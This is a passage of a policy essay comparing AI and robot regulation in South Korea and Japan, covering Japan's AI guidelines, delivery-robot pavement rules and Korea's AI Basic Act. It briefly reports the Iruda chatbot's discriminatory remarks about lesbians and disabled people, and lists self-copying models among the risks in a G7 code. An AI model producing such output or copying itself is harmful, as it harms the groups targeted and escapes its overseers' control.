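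The misuse began in early 2020, months before the standards existed, so they could not have prevented it from starting. Public pressure, rather than the law, led Scatter Lab to suspend its Iruda chatbot in January 2021, three months before the commission's decision.

Data-protection law also covered only part of the problem. The commission could punish the company for how it had obtained the messages, but not for what Iruda said about lesbians or disabled people. The diversity requirement in the ethics standards covered discriminatory output, but no agency could enforce it. Some users had also harassed the chatbot, which the 2007 draft charter would have told them not to do.

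## Japan's AI guidelines, 2016 to 2026

Japan started writing principles for AI more than four years before Korea issued its ethics standards. In April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight principles for AI developers at a G7 meeting in Takamatsu, Japan. The government has since issued a series of guidelines for people who build, sell and use AI, none of which carries a penalty. The current one, Version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, dates from March 2026 and covers robots as well as software.

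### From Takamatsu to controllable AI

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecoms, proposed the Takamatsu principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. MIC credits the meeting with triggering the G7 and OECD discussions that preceded the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, which the G20 adapted a month later. MIC has reason to overstate its own influence, but the engineering association IEEE also acknowledged the proposal as one of the sources for its December 2016 draft on ethical design, according to Tanaka's slides on developments in Europe and America, *欧米におけるAI・ロボティックスにかかる合意形成の動向* (2017).

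Tanaka presented those slides to MIC's drafting subcommittee on 16 February 2017, the day the European Parliament voted on its robot resolution. The drafters therefore knew about electronic persons, robot registers and licences for designers. MIC left all three out of the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, which it published in July 2017.

The draft guidelines kept the eight principles and added a ninth, collaboration, meaning that AI systems should be able to connect and work with one another. Under the most distinctive principle, controllability, developers should assess beforehand whether people could keep control of a system, for example by testing it in a laboratory or other closed space. They should also check that people, or other trustworthy AI systems, could supervise it and shut it down, disconnect it from the network or repair it.

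Under this principle, a company developing an AI to direct driverless forklifts, for example, would first run them in an empty hall and deliberately cut the network connection. If the forklifts kept following their last command, the off switch would be useless in the situation it was meant for. The principle applied only as far as the technology reasonably allowed, so a developer could argue that a very complex system was impossible to test fully.

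The safety principle dealt directly with robots. Developers whose AI moved machinery were first to reduce the basic hazard, such as the energy of the moving parts, and then to add protection such as automatic braking. METI's 2007 robot safety guidelines used the same order. MIC may have taken it from those guidelines or from the machine-safety standards underlying both documents.

### Society 5.0 and the principles of 2019

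The government's wider aim was "Society 5.0", a term from its 2016 science plan. The first four societies were based on hunting, farming, industry and information. In the fifth, sensors collect data from the physical world, computers analyse it, and machines and services apply the results there. For example, a sensor in a field might detect dry soil, and an AI system would then send a robot to water it. As in early robot policy, officials expected this to both produce economic growth and solve social problems, above all the shortage of workers in an ageing country.

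In March 2019 a government council adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. It sets out three basic values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles: human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The text, which Digital Watch reproduces, also calls for an "AI-Ready Society", with changes to industry, institutions and people's skills so that Japan can use AI safely. This resembles the "robot barrier-free" idea of 2015, but concerns schools and companies rather than physical obstacles such as doorsteps.

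The council addressed these principles to society as a whole, and especially to lawmakers and officials. MIC's *AI Utilization Guidelines* of August 2019, which MIC says grew out of draft principles from July 2018, were more practical. They extended responsibility beyond developers to the people who use AI or provide it as a service, and added principles on data quality and fairness. The 2017 guidelines had offered little guidance on harm caused by how a system is used, such as when a hospital feeds blurred scans to a well-designed diagnostic system.

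### METI's case against a general AI law

Japan already had many AI principles by 2020, and Ichikawa (2025) dates the move "from principle to practice" to that year. METI asked a group of experts whether the next step should be a law. The group published an interim report in January 2021 and a revised one in July, three months after the European Commission proposed binding rules for high-risk AI. The group concluded that Japan did not need a general binding law on AI for the time being.

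METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) contains several arguments that support this conclusion:

- **Speed:** detailed laws fall behind the technology, so they miss new risks and obstruct useful products.
- **Knowledge:** companies know far more about their own systems than regulators do, so they should help to design the rules and monitor compliance.
- **Variety:** AI raises different problems in a car, a bank and a police station, and rules for each use may fit better than one general law.
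- **Lack of agreement:** no government had yet passed a general AI law, and fourteen EU members had called for soft law.

The last argument no longer holds, since the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The argument from variety is better, but it supports writing more rules for individual sectors, and issuing a voluntary guideline doesn't accomplish that.

Speed is a good argument against detailed obligations but a much weaker one against a short law that sets goals. METI's experts relied on an earlier METI study that favoured this kind of regulation, in which the law defines the result and companies choose how to reach it. The study also suggested either requiring companies to disclose information or giving them incentives to do so. A law with a few general goals and a duty of disclosure would have fitted this theory quite well.

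METI instead issued *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021) alongside the July report, and Version 1.1 in January 2022. These guidelines covered how to run a company that uses AI, whereas MIC's explained principles one by one.

### Agile governance, worked through for a hiring tool

METI called its method "agile governance". A company repeatedly analyses risks, sets goals, designs a system of controls, runs it, evaluates it and revises it. The analysis comes before the goals because the company may find that it shouldn't use the AI at all. The government is supposed to review its own rules in a similar way.

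A hypothetical delivery company receives 2,000 job applications a year and wants to buy software that scores CVs. The numbers are illustrative, and the safeguards come partly from the current business guidelines.

1. **Analyse the risks.** The software would save recruiters several weeks of reading. But its developer trained it on people whom companies had hired in the past, mostly men, so it may mark women down for career breaks. Applicants may also object to a machine judging them.
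2. **Set goals.** The company decides that no one will be rejected on the score alone, and that the shortlisting rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men.
3. **Design the controls.** It tells applicants about the software and puts a named manager in charge. Recruiters must write down their own view of a CV before they see the score, because people tend to trust a machine's answer too much.
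4. **Run it.** The company keeps records of scores and decisions, and gives an explanation to rejected applicants who ask for one.
5. **Evaluate.** After six months, it has shortlisted 150 of 600 men, or 25%, and 64 of 400 women, or 16%. The women's rate is only 64% of the men's. Recruiters have also disagreed with the software in just 10 of 1,000 cases, which suggests that they are mostly copying it.
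6. **Revise.** The company stops using the scores, gives the figures to the supplier, and asks the developer to look for the cause. It then goes back to the first step before deciding whether to use the software again.

Without the fifth step, the company's result would have been unfair despite its fairness policy. A fixed rule, such as a ban on asking for an applicant's sex, might not have helped either, since the software could have inferred the applicant's sex from a career break.

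The weakness is that the company chooses its own target. If it had chosen 60%, the same result would have counted as a success. The revision also does nothing for the women who missed the shortlist in the first six months unless the company reopens their applications, which no one can force it to do under the guidelines.

### The Hiroshima process

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the older guidelines look narrow. METI's 2021 report had covered only "weak AI", mainly machine learning for particular tasks, whereas the new systems could write essays, computer programs and fake news stories. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and used its May summit to start the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on international rules for generative AI.

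In October the G7 agreed on eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, partly through independent outside testers. They should consider risks including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and AI that controls physical systems. They should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft, and label AI-generated content where technically possible. In December the G7 extended the principles, where relevant, to everyone who provides or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use.

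The code is voluntary. Since February 2025 developers have been able to report, also voluntarily, on how they follow it, and the OECD publishes their answers. By March 2026, MIC counted 25 reports, nine of them from Japanese companies. Participants told the ministry that reporting had improved coordination between their teams and helped them compare their practices with international standards. This is plausible, but the organisations that chose to report were probably among the better run. Developers in several countries answered the same questions, which makes them easier to compare.

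### The AI Guidelines for Business

By 2024 a Japanese company had to consult two MIC texts and one from METI. The ministries merged them into the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. They planned from the start to revise the document often and have done so three times:

- **Version 1.01 (November 2024)** made minor updates.
- **Version 1.1 (March 2025)** added, among other things, a reference to an international partnership on responsible AI, as Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a law firm, noted. It dealt with the risks of AI agents only in a footnote.
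- **Version 1.2 (31 March 2026)** defined AI agents and "physical AI", and expanded the advice on assessing risk.

MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) repeats the argument from speed to justify soft law. It divides companies and public bodies into developers, providers and business users, though one company can have several of these roles. In the hiring example, the developer trains the scoring model, the provider builds it into recruitment software, and the delivery company is the business user.

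| Role | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Developer | Obtain training data lawfully, check for unfair bias, define the range of safe use, keep records that others can check, and warn providers about limits and risks |
| Provider | Stay within the developer's intended range, check whether customers' conditions differ from it, monitor results for bias, fix security weaknesses, and tell users about failures and updates |
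| Business user | Follow the instructions, enter accurate data, check results before relying on them, protect personal data, and answer questions from the people affected |

Under the guidelines, a business user that evaluates people with AI should tell them it is doing so, have a human make a reasonable judgment, and explain the result on request. The guidelines place no duties on private individuals, whereas Korea's 2007 draft charter had a chapter for users.

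Controllability, previously a separate principle, is now one item under safety. Under the current guidelines, companies should make sure that people can control the AI "as necessary", depending on its purpose and the harm it could do. This gives companies more room for judgment than the 2017 text, which named shutting down and disconnecting as possible measures.

### Agents and robots

The guidelines define an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". One example is a program that chooses and books a hotel without asking about each step. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, processes it with an AI model, works out how to achieve a goal that people have set, and acts without human intervention. Examples include self-driving cars and autonomous mobile robots.

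Japan's definition of physical AI is close to Korea's statutory definition of an intelligent robot, a device that perceives, judges and moves by itself. The main difference is that Japan's requires an AI model. A simple robot vacuum that turns round when it hits a wall might meet the Korean definition but not the Japanese one. The government panel that revises the guidelines considered a draft that also required hardware for acting on the world, such as motors. The ministries dropped this wording, so it is less clear how far the final definition covers things other than robots.

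*AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), the panel secretariat's discussion paper for the revision, lists eight risks of physical AI, including faulty sensors, secret recording, accidents, dangerous shortcuts that a machine learns by itself, and hardware that becomes unreliable with age. Several of its examples were real incidents, such as a prototype cleaning robot that leaked pictures from inside homes and an industrial robot that killed a man after mistaking him for cargo. The secretariat proposed measures that would have been familiar to a robot engineer in 2007. Developers would build in emergency stops and simulate abnormal situations, providers would carry out regular safety checks, and users would choose suitable places for the machine and follow safety procedures.

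It proposed that a person approve agents' high-risk actions and that each agent have as few permissions as possible. An agent that books hotels, for example, doesn't need access to the company's payroll. Minoda (2026), a lawyer who reviewed Version 1.2, reports that the final appendix includes human judgment and minimal permissions. The appendix also warns about data left behind in hardware, such as a used robot's recordings of its previous owner's home.

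The main text still has very little on robots. Developers and providers should try to minimise risks such as losing control of a robot connected to the AI, but the text sets no limits on the robot's speed or force. A company would have to find those limits in the robot safety standards. The secretariat also left the question of who pays after an accident to a separate METI study group.

### Who follows them, and which laws still bind

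The panel surveyed members of five industry associations in October 2025 and found that 81% knew about the guidelines and 46% used them. More than two in five of the companies that knew about the guidelines therefore did not use them. The rate of use across Japanese business is probably lower, because one of the associations exists to promote AI governance and its members are much more likely than a small building firm to have read a government document on the subject.

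Respondents most often reported using the guidelines to write or update internal rules, with 41 answers. Thirty had shared the guidelines inside their organisation, and 23 had used them to identify their most important risks. Only ten had used them for contracts or agreements with others, although a contract is one of the few ways to make a voluntary guideline enforceable.

Companies and panel members complained that the guidelines were too long and that words such as "appropriate" didn't tell them what to do. One compared the text to a dictionary when readers wanted instructions. Another objected that nothing compels anyone to comply, and suggested giving some benefit to companies that do. The ministries have since produced a draft handbook and a chatbot, and Fujitsu has turned the principles into a traditional card game. These will help companies that want to follow the guidelines, but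 they give no incentive to companies that would rather avoid the cost.

The usual reply to this objection is that other laws still bind everyone, and the guidelines tell companies to obey them. The Recruit Career case gives this reply some support. The job-search company had used students' browsing data to predict how likely they were to turn down a job offer, and had sold the scores to dozens of employers. In August 2019, Japan's privacy commission issued a formal recommendation against the company under the data-protection law, and labour officials also intervened, both without needing an AI law.

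Existing laws cover some harms much better than others. METI's 2021 report cites a proposal by European legal scholars that separates physical risks, such as injuries, from social ones, such as discrimination. The scholars thought that product safety and liability laws, with some extensions, could deal with the physical risks, but that the social risks needed new rules.

By this reasoning, Japan's approach works better for a delivery robot than for the hiring software. The robot must follow traffic law, and its maker is liable for defects. Japanese law also bans sex discrimination in recruitment, but its rules on indirect discrimination cover only a few criteria, such as height and willingness to relocate, and not a score that happens to penalise career breaks. The women in the example would probably have to rely on the voluntary guidelines, and they would first have to find out that the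 software had treated them differently.

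## Delivery robots on pavements, 2019 to 2026

Until 2023, ordinary traffic law in South Korea and Japan meant that delivery robots were supposed to travel on the road. South Korea's Road Traffic Act treated them as vehicles and barred them from pavements and pedestrian crossings. Japan's law put them in classes such as mopeds, although many moved no faster than a person on foot. Both governments first let companies test robots on pavements as an exception, under temporary permits, and in 2023 both introduced permanent rules specifically for these robots.

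### Tests with a human escort

Korea used a regulatory sandbox, which suspends a rule for one project so that a company can test something the rule forbids. The robot maker ROBOTIS received the robot industry's first exemption from the Road Traffic Act in 2019. By November 2023, 14 companies were testing outdoor robots in the sandbox, according to Shin and Jeong's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*.

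The permits were strict. Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service* (2022) lists the conditions of the permit that the company Mobin received in August 2022. Mobin needed exemptions from the laws on road traffic, pedestrian safety and personal information, the last because its robot films everyone it passes. The robot first had to pass an indoor stability test similar to ISO 13482, the standard for care robots. It could then run only on a fixed course with wide pavements, where workers had to repair bad surfaces beforehand. It had to stay indoors during rush hour, when children were travelling to or from school, and in strong wind, heavy rain or fog. It had to stop for nearby pedestrians and let them pass, and any accident involving a pedestrian would end the test drive at once.

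Officials worried that nobody would be responsible if a robot without a driver committed a traffic offence. They therefore required a person with a driving licence to accompany the robot and count as its driver. The police could then hold the escort responsible, even if the software was at fault and the escort had done nothing wrong. The rule also made the service pointless as a business, because a company that had to send a person with every delivery could have that person carry it.

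The permit also required Mobin to delete personal information from the robot's video after each delivery, and allowed it to use video for machine learning only once nobody in it could be identified. The maker of the Iruda chatbot had been penalised a year earlier for lacking such precautions.

Japan's police kept using the road-use permit, which they had adapted for robots after the Fukuoka zone. METI's summary of the traffic reform describes separate test procedures for robots with staff close by and robots with staff watching from a distance. The police later added a shorter procedure for small, slow robots that had driven for at least 240 hours, the equivalent of only 30 eight-hour days.

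The police also convened experts, who met from July 2020 to November 2021. They recommended classifying new kinds of vehicle by top speed and size, according to a Cabinet Office white paper. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in April 2022, and the new rules took effect on 1 April 2023.

### Japan: a week's notice to the police

Japanese law calls these machines "remotely operated small vehicles". NEDO and METI's *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024), a handbook for companies that want to use delivery robots, lists the requirements. A robot may be at most 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, not counting sensors on top. It must have an electric motor, no dangerous sharp edges and a top speed of no more than 6 km/h. It also needs an emergency stop button that people can easily reach from the front and the back.

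The size limits match those for electric wheelchairs, a sensible shortcut because pavements already have to accommodate wheelchairs. The robot follows pedestrian signals and uses pedestrian crossings, but must give way to people.

Operators don't need a permit, but they must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, at least a week before starting. The notice says where the robot will run, where its remote operator will be and how to contact them. Kagoshima's prefectural police gave the reasons for these rules in a 2023 circular. Trials had shown that such robots could travel like pedestrians if operators took certain precautions, so a general ban was no longer necessary. But officers still had to know whom to call, because the person in charge would not be with the robot.

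The operator also attaches evidence that the robot is safe, normally a certificate from the Robot Delivery Association. The association, founded in 2022, writes the safety standard and tests robots against it. Its members include robot companies, so the industry is largely checking itself. A police officer can still stop or move a dangerous robot on the spot, and the commission can inspect the operator's offices and order it to suspend the service.

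The circular defines remote operation quite narrowly. A person more than a metre or two away must be able to drive the robot forwards and backwards, turn it and change its speed. An off switch alone is not enough. The robot may brake or swerve by itself to avoid an obstacle, but a fully automatic robot that no remote person can control falls outside the law. Human control is therefore a binding condition for these robots on the pavement, while Japan's AI guidelines only recommend that people be able to control AI where necessary.

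### Korea: a certificate and an insurance policy

From 19 October 2023, Korea's Road Traffic Act treated approved outdoor robots as pedestrians. Amendments to the Intelligent Robots Act took effect on 17 November, fifteen months after lawmakers introduced them, according to Digital Policy Alert. They added the Act's first serious safety duties in a new chapter. The contents list from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources shows that its three articles cover safety certification, revoking a certificate and compulsory insurance.

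A robot may weigh up to 500 kilograms with its load and be up to 80 centimetres wide. Its speed limit is between 5 and 15 km/h depending on its weight, according to the certification firm GCA Korea. The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement examines each model on 16 points, including stability, speed control, obstacle detection, emergency stops, remote operation, crossing roads and staying inside the permitted area. The Act created the Institute to promote the industry, so examining robots gives it a conflict of interest much like the one in Japan.

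| | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 500 kg, including load | None in the traffic rules |
| Maximum width | 80 cm | 70 cm |
| Maximum speed | 5 to 15 km/h, depending on weight | 6 km/h |
| Safety check | 16-point certification by a public agency | Usually a review by the industry association |
| Human control | Remote operation is one of the test items | A remote person must be able to drive the robot |
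| Insurance | Compulsory | Expected, but not among the papers for the police |

An operator can be fined 30,000 won if its robot jaywalks. The fine is too small to deter a company, but losing the certificate would cost it far more.

Delivery robots in Korea faced another legal obstacle besides pavement access. In October 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *Robots Want to Work More* pointed out that the country's parcel-delivery law still recognised only lorries and two-wheeled vehicles. Parliament was discussing an amendment.

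### One robot in Seoul and Tokyo

Hyundai's MobED Pro, a four-wheeled carrier, shows how much the two systems differ. Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets*, reports that its certified specifications are a width of 75 centimetres, a maximum weight of 132.5 kilograms and a top speed of 10 km/h.

In Korea, the steps are:

1. **Check the limits.** The robot is within the width and weight limits. Its weight is probably also why it may not go faster than 10 km/h.
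2. **Pass the tests.** Hyundai applied without the road-crossing tests and received its certificate on 22 June 2026. The robot therefore may not use pedestrian crossings. Its short-range radio link also means that the operator must keep it in sight.
3. **Buy insurance.** Whoever operates the robot needs cover before it goes out.
4. **Choose a place.** A park, campus or factory site would suit it, but a restaurant with customers across the road would not.

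In Japan, the robot fails at the first step because it is five centimetres too wide and its top speed is 4 km/h over the limit. Promising to drive it slowly wouldn't help, because the limit applies to its top speed. Hyundai could ask the police for a road-use permit and run a trial. For a regular service, it would have to build a narrower version that cannot exceed 6 km/h, check that the length, height and stop buttons meet the rules, pass the safety review, and then give the police a week's notice.

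The speed difference matters more than the five centimetres. The energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A fully loaded MobED Pro has about 510 joules of kinetic energy at 10 km/h and would have about 180 at 6 km/h, the Japanese speed limit. But Japan's traffic rules set no weight limit, so a 500-kilogram robot could have about 690 joules at that speed. The association might well reject such a robot in its review, since makers must submit a risk assessment. Even so, Korea's method of lowering the speed limit as weight rises deals with the danger more directly.

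A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot in South Korea or Japan can claim for treatment and lost earnings against the operator if the operator was careless, or against the maker if the robot was defective. Under the new rules, the pedestrian must still find out which of them was at fault.

Korea's insurance requirement makes it more likely that money will be available for compensation. The Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Partners with DB Insurance for Autonomous Driving Robot Insurance Collaboration* describes a policy from the sandbox period that covered up to 180 million won for injury and up to 1 billion won for property damage. If the operator was at fault in a 200 million won injury claim under that policy, the insurer would pay 180 million and the operator the other 20 million.

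Japanese operators are supposed to have insurance too. The NEDO and METI handbook treats premiums as a normal running cost and an insurer as part of the team. But a company can complete its notification without showing the police proof of insurance. If an uninsured company went bankrupt, an injured pedestrian could win in court and still receive nothing. Large retailers would probably have insurance regardless of the rules, so this gap matters most with small operators.

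### Robots in service, and the accident record

Korea's first certificates came in January 2024. ROBOTIS and its rival Newbility have both been called the first company to get one. *Avoiding Obstacles and Slowing Down with 'AI Eyes'* (Song, 2024) reports that six robots had passed by August 2024, with an average maximum weight of about 94 kilograms. More robots have passed since then, including Hyundai's.

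Song followed one of the ROBOTIS machines, GAEMI, on a coffee delivery in Seoul. It steered round a motorcycle parked illegally on the pavement and asked people who were photographing it to let it through. On clear stretches it reached about 8 km/h, faster than Japan allows. It crossed several roads without traffic lights, carrying a flag because drivers might not see a robot 73 centimetres tall. A woman with her three-year-old thought it slow enough to be safe around children, but wondered how it would cope with cars.

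GAEMI made more than 2,400 deliveries between May and early July 2024 without an accident, and a police official told Song that there had been no accidents since the pavement trials began in 2019.

This is good news but fairly weak evidence of safety. If the risk were one accident in every 800 deliveries, a company would have about a 5% chance of completing 2,400 without one. The earlier trials are also a poor guide to the safety of unaccompanied robots, because permits like Mobin's required an escort and kept robots away from crowds and bad weather.

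It is unclear how many delivery robots operators in Japan have reported to the authorities, or how many accidents the robots have had. Operators notify individual prefectures, and the Robot Delivery Association lists only its own members' notifications. Services have spread, however. Uber Eats announced one for Tokyo in early 2024, using American-built robots monitored remotely by Mitsubishi Electric staff, according to The Star's *Uber Eats’ self-driving delivery robots hit Japan* (2024). In May 2025, robots from the start-up LOMBY began delivering 7-Eleven orders in Tokyo's western suburbs, as Tokyo Updates' *Delivery of the Future Begins in Aspiring Smart City Minami-Osawa* reported.

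Newbility delivers food by robot in Seoul and Incheon, and in August 2026 it started a five-week trial near a Tokyo railway station, according to *Robotic Hands Exported to 19 Countries, Delivery Trials in Japan* (Shin, 2026). A Korean certificate does not replace the Japanese notification, but it might help show what the robot can do.

### Humanoids and AI-driven robots

By 2026, both countries were more excited about humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies that use AI to learn a range of tasks. The Korean industry ministry wants Korea to be one of the top three makers. In March it met Hyundai and smaller robot firms to discuss training data, Korean-made parts, factory trials and changes to regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Explosive Growth in the Humanoid Market*. Korean policy still mostly promoted the industry. Humanoids there were expected to remain largely in research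 and demonstrations for now, according to the Shanghai Library's *韩国机器人产业机遇与中国企业出海报告* (2026), a guide for Chinese robot firms entering Korea.

Japan's AI business guidelines already cover such robots, and researchers want to test humanoids among residents. eWeek's *Tokyo Plans Robot City Testbed in Meguro Ward* describes a planned district with humanoids, delivery drones and robots that grow vegetables. Kei Sakaguchi, a professor on the project, called humanoids "key to realizing future cities".

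The pavement rules would not help most humanoid robots. An adult-sized humanoid is taller than Japan's 120-centimetre limit, and it is doubtful whether a machine with legs counts as a "small vehicle". Testing one would require a road-use permit, as testing wheeled robots did before 2023. In Korea, a humanoid could more easily meet the weight and width limits, but the applicant would have to show that it could stay upright, because a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody, whereas a wheeled one stops.

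In Korea, a delivery robot needs a certificate under robot law, must obey traffic law, and is subject to data-protection law when it films passers-by. The AI Basic Act can also apply to its steering software, with extra duties if the use counts as high-impact. The Shanghai guide lists these overlapping requirements among the main risks for foreign firms. Japan has fewer binding rules because companies can ignore its AI guidelines without penalty, though they must still comply with the police.

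The layers of regulation work together least well when a robot's software changes. A new AI model could make a certified robot worse at recognising children without altering its weight, width or top speed. The robot would look the same to a police officer, and its certificate would still be based on a test of the old software.

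## Korea's AI Basic Act, 2020 to 2026

South Korea's ethics standards of December 2020 gave the science ministry no power over companies like Scatter Lab, the maker of Iruda. Lawmakers had begun work on a binding law that summer, when the first general AI bill reached parliament, but parliament did not pass the AI Basic Act until 26 December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

### Seven bills, then nineteen

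In February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee merged seven AI bills into one. Its most disputed rule, "permit first, regulate later", would have let anyone develop and sell AI. The government could have stepped in only if a product threatened people's lives, safety or rights, or seriously harmed the public interest. A company could have sold software for spotting benefit fraud without a prior check, for example, and officials would have had to identify any danger themselves. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission wanted the rule removed. The bill expired with that parliament in May 2024, and the final Act does not contain the rule.

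Other lawmakers wanted more protection. One competing proposal, which Digital Policy Alert calls the *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability*, set out rights for users of high-risk AI and a procedure for mediating disputes. The AI Basic Act did not include that procedure either.

The next parliament started again with 19 bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor, writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (2025) that the merged text passed with overwhelming support from both sides. The parties agreed on little else at the time, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law.

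In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, gives two reasons for the Act's form. The science ministry wanted a law quickly, partly to extend its authority over AI, and it needed the support of civic groups and progressive lawmakers who wanted strict safeguards. The term "high-impact AI" came from a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025, two weeks before Korea promulgated its own Act.

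Civic groups got "permit first" removed and won binding duties for AI that affects people's safety or rights, but not a list of banned uses or a right to compensation. Industry got many support measures, low fines and an end to years of guessing what the law would be. Companies welcomed that certainty in December 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, but they turned out to have less of it than they thought.

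### Aims, plans and institutions

Under Article 1, the Act aims to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. Article 2 defines AI as the electronic reproduction of human mental abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement or understanding language (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by the research centre CSET, 2025). This definition covers software with no machine attached, unlike the one in the Robots Act. The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

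The science minister must write a basic plan every three years with the other ministries. A national committee under the president, which the Act originally called the National AI Committee, oversees AI policy across the government. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that the government launched it in September 2025 as the National AI Strategy Committee and that parliament put the new name into the Act that December. The same amendment enlarged the committee, defined "training data" and gave AI research institutes a legal basis.

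In February 2026 the committee adopted an action plan with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a review for the Stimson Center. The Act also provides for an AI Safety Institute to study risks and a separate AI Policy Center. The government had opened the institute a month before the vote on the Act, but the center still did not exist in July 2026.

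The Act's longest chapter is on industry. It lets the government fund research, training data, data centres, start-ups, specialist training and exports, help small firms adopt AI, and designate AI clusters. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of contents, 17 of the Act's 46 articles (37%) are in this chapter, and six (13%) set out the main duties of AI companies. Seungmin Helen Lee reports that lawmakers like to say 80 to 90% of the Act is about promoting AI. The share reaches 87% only if every article outside those six counts as promotion, including those on definitions, committees, ethics, surveys and penalties.

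Article 27 allows but does not require the government to adopt AI ethics principles covering safety, access for everyone and AI's contribution to human life. Companies and universities can likewise choose whether to set up their own ethics committees.

The binding part of the Act begins with Article 31. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lawyer Andrew Eichen divides it into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for the largest models, and wider duties for high-impact AI. The Act covers all three briefly, and much of the practical detail is in a decree and nonbinding ministry guidelines.

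### Notices and labels

A company that offers a product using generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. It can do this in its terms of service, in a manual or on the screen. If the AI generates text, pictures or sound, the company must also label the output. For realistic fakes, such as a video of a politician giving a speech that never happened, the company must consider the audience's age and physical condition and make the notice clear enough for them to recognise.

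The labeling rules depend on whether AI output stays inside the service. Inside a chatbot or game, a logo or an on-screen message is enough. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* describes two options for output that users can download or share. The company can add a mark that people can see or hear, or it can hide a machine-readable mark in the file and tell the user in text or speech that AI made it. An animated webtoon that nobody would mistake for reality can carry an invisible watermark. Companies don't have to give notice when the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

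The transparency requirement has caused more confusion than anything else in the Act. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, according to Jo Byeo-ri's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). Companies complained that invisible watermarks were hardly worth using if they had to add a spoken or written notice anyway.

A bill by the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo would divide the labelling between a model's developer, who would add a hidden, machine-readable mark, and the service using the model, which would add a visible one. This seems an obvious improvement, because a small shop that adds someone else's image generator to its website may have no way to insert a hidden mark, whereas the developer can do so easily.

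### The 10²⁶ threshold

Article 32 covers very large models. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report to the ministry. The enforcement decree applies these duties to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations (floating-point operations). To be covered, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of affecting fundamental rights widely, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

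The number is a total and not a speed, although the English version of the ministry's own press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives it as operations "per second". A computing cluster that does 10¹⁹ useful operations a second would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach it. Engineers often estimate the compute for training a language model as

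C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ and is above it.

Figures from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, show how high this threshold is. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less. The count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training, according to a post on the LessWrong forum, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

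In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If so, Article 32 could apply to the strongest systems but not to those just below them, which are cheaper to run and may well have more users.

That is defensible if the rule is meant only for extreme risks from the most powerful AI. But the threshold will become less effective over time. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same computing. A future model could match today's strongest one and still fall below 10²⁶. Some developers will still exceed the threshold by training ever larger models, but avoiding the rule will get easier each year.

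Training compute is also hard to check from outside. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so the ministry would have to rely mainly on what companies report. Draft guidelines accept several ways of measuring compute, including a theoretical estimate, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Under the accompanying draft notice, an operator would report within three months of confirming that its system is covered, and then every year. It would also report within a month of a major change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

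The ministry can lower the computing threshold by decree, but replacing it with a test of what a model can do would take an amendment, because Article 32 itself refers to the amount of computation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows. In August 2026 the lawmaker Kim Sung-won proposed an amendment that would let the state designate models as high-risk if they seriously threatened national security or public safety.

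### High-impact AI

High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that someone uses in one of ten fields:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
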